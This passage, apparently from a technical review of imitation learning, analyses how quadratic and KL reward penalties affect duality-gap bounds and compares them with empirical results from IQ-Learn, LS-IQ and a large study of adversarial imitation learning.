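The output is the uniform mixture of the N policies together with the average reward. With ω = ½ and α at most 1, the duality gap of the penalised game is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

(T/α)(d_R + ln R)/N + (T/α)(ln R)/m + (T⁵/β)·d_Q·ln Q/N.

R and Q measure the sizes of the reward and value-function classes, and d_R and d_Q measure how long the algorithm's predictions can keep failing on new states. For fixed penalties, the gap is of order 1/N + 1/m, even when the expert acts at random. The theorem requires a convex reward class and a value class that can represent every regression target. Moving ω towards 0 or 1 weakens the bound, because it removes the curvature from one of the two data sources.

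Exploration still dominates the bound. With T = 20 steps and α = β, the factor on the planning term is 160,000 times that on the reward player's term. If the reward player's average regret fell only as T/√N, it would overtake the planning term after about T⁸/β² episodes, or 26 billion for β = 1, ignoring class sizes and constants. The planning term's T⁵ may be loose, and the paper has no experiments to test it. But on these bounds, curvature in the reward affects the rate in ε and makes little difference to a run of realistic length.

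### What the penalised gap leaves out

For plain imitation, these rates are impossible in general. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, for an expert whose returns have variance σ², learning to within ε takes on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations, even if the learner can interact online. For interaction, Li and colleagues have the 1/ε² bound with the factor e^(−m). They also cite a bound without that factor from Moulin and colleagues' study of demonstrations without actions. Zhou and colleagues say that their theorem does not contradict such lower bounds, because it controls a different quantity. They add that the rates do not carry over to plain imitation without accounting for the bias from the penalties.

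In the two-road game with α = 1, ω = ½ and no KL penalty, the expert goes left 70 per cent of the time. A learner who goes left 50 per cent of the time has a penalised gap of 0.083 under the worst reward and a plain gap of 0.4. At 60 per cent, these gaps are 0.022 and 0.2. Halving the mismatch halves the plain gap but cuts the penalised gap to about a quarter. A sampling error of order 1/√m therefore gives a penalised gap of order 1/m, as it did for the KL divergence of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour.

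If the learner can match the expert, the quadratic penalty alone does not change the solution, since a perfect match still has a gap of zero, but combining it with the KL penalty does. An unbounded reward could otherwise grow until it offset the learner's preference for randomness, but the quadratic penalty increases with the size of the reward, so the offset is incomplete. With a uniform reference and α = 1, the solution of the two-road game is 68 per cent left for β = 0.1 and about 60 per cent for β = 1, and no amount of data brings it to the expert's 70 per cent.

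Weakening the penalties reduces the bias but also the curvature. The effect is easy to calculate for the OGD game at the start of this section, with a learner who best-responds and can match the expert. The penalised gap is at most (1 + α)²(1 + ln N)/(2αN). If the mismatch vector has length x, the plain gap is x, and the penalised gap is x²/(2α) when x is at most α and x − α/2 otherwise. After 10,000 rounds this gives:

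| Penalty α | Bound on penalised gap | Bound on plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| None, ordinary OGD | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The plain bound is at least about 0.033 for every α, so ordinary OGD gives a better guarantee on the plain gap.

A similar calculation works for Dually Regularized AIL. Let K be the expert's KL divergence from the reference policy over an episode. A penalised gap of ε implies a plain gap of at most

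ε + βK + αT/2.

To guarantee a plain gap of ε₀, we can make each term ε₀/3, which makes α and β shrink in proportion to ε₀. The number of episodes grows as 1/(αε) and 1/(βε), and the number of demonstrations as 1/(αε), so both are of order 1/ε₀², the same as for the unpenalised methods. A good reference policy helps by making K small, which permits a larger β.

### Penalties in practice

Researchers used quadratic reward penalties before anyone had proved these rates. IQ-Learn (2021) trains an action-value function and computes the reward from it. It can do this because, for a fixed policy, each value function corresponds to exactly one reward, as *RIZE* (2025) explains. In IQ-Learn's theory, the penalty on r² applies only to the expert's data, but the implementation for continuous control also applies it to the learner's data, which worked much better.

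Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) explain why in *LS-IQ*. If the penalty applies only to the expert's data, the best reward has d_E in the denominator, so its magnitude can be enormous where the expert rarely goes. Suppose the expert visits a state 1 per cent of the time and the learner 50 per cent. With the penalty constant they use in the derivation (α = 1 in the notation here), the best reward is −49. Applying the penalty equally to the expert's and learner's data changes it to −1.9, and the best reward then always lies between −2 and 2. The learner then minimises a bounded χ² divergence, a measure of squared mismatch, between the expert and an even mixture of expert and learner.

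On six simulated robots, with 1 to 25 demonstrations and five seeds, LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, IQ-Learn and two other baselines. Besides adding the penalty, Al-Hafez and colleagues corrected how the method values states that end an episode, and gave the value function a fixed target on expert data. In their ablations, the fixed target helped a lot. Adding the r² term to the learner's objective, which the theory requires and IQ-Learn had left out, made little difference.

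Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran a much broader comparison in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying over 50 design choices, including seven ways of regularising the discriminator. On the four easiest tasks, regularisation helped little or not at all. It mattered more for the humanoid and for a robotic hand, and more with human demonstrations than with those from a trained agent. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, did best overall, and gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay did almost as well.

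None of the seven is a quadratic penalty on the reward itself, so the study does not test the mechanism in the theorem. Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties make the reward smooth in its inputs, whereas the quadratic penalty limits the reward's size and, as Zhou and colleagues note, need not make it smooth. Weight decay is a quadratic penalty, but it applies to the network's weights, and the payoff is not concave in those weights.

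Orsini and colleagues report two other findings that bear more directly on the outer loop. Discriminators without a regulariser did best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the policy. They suspect that such slow updates themselves act as a regulariser. The discriminator also did best when it trained on as much of the learner's past data as possible, which is how a neural network approximates follow-the-regularised-leader.
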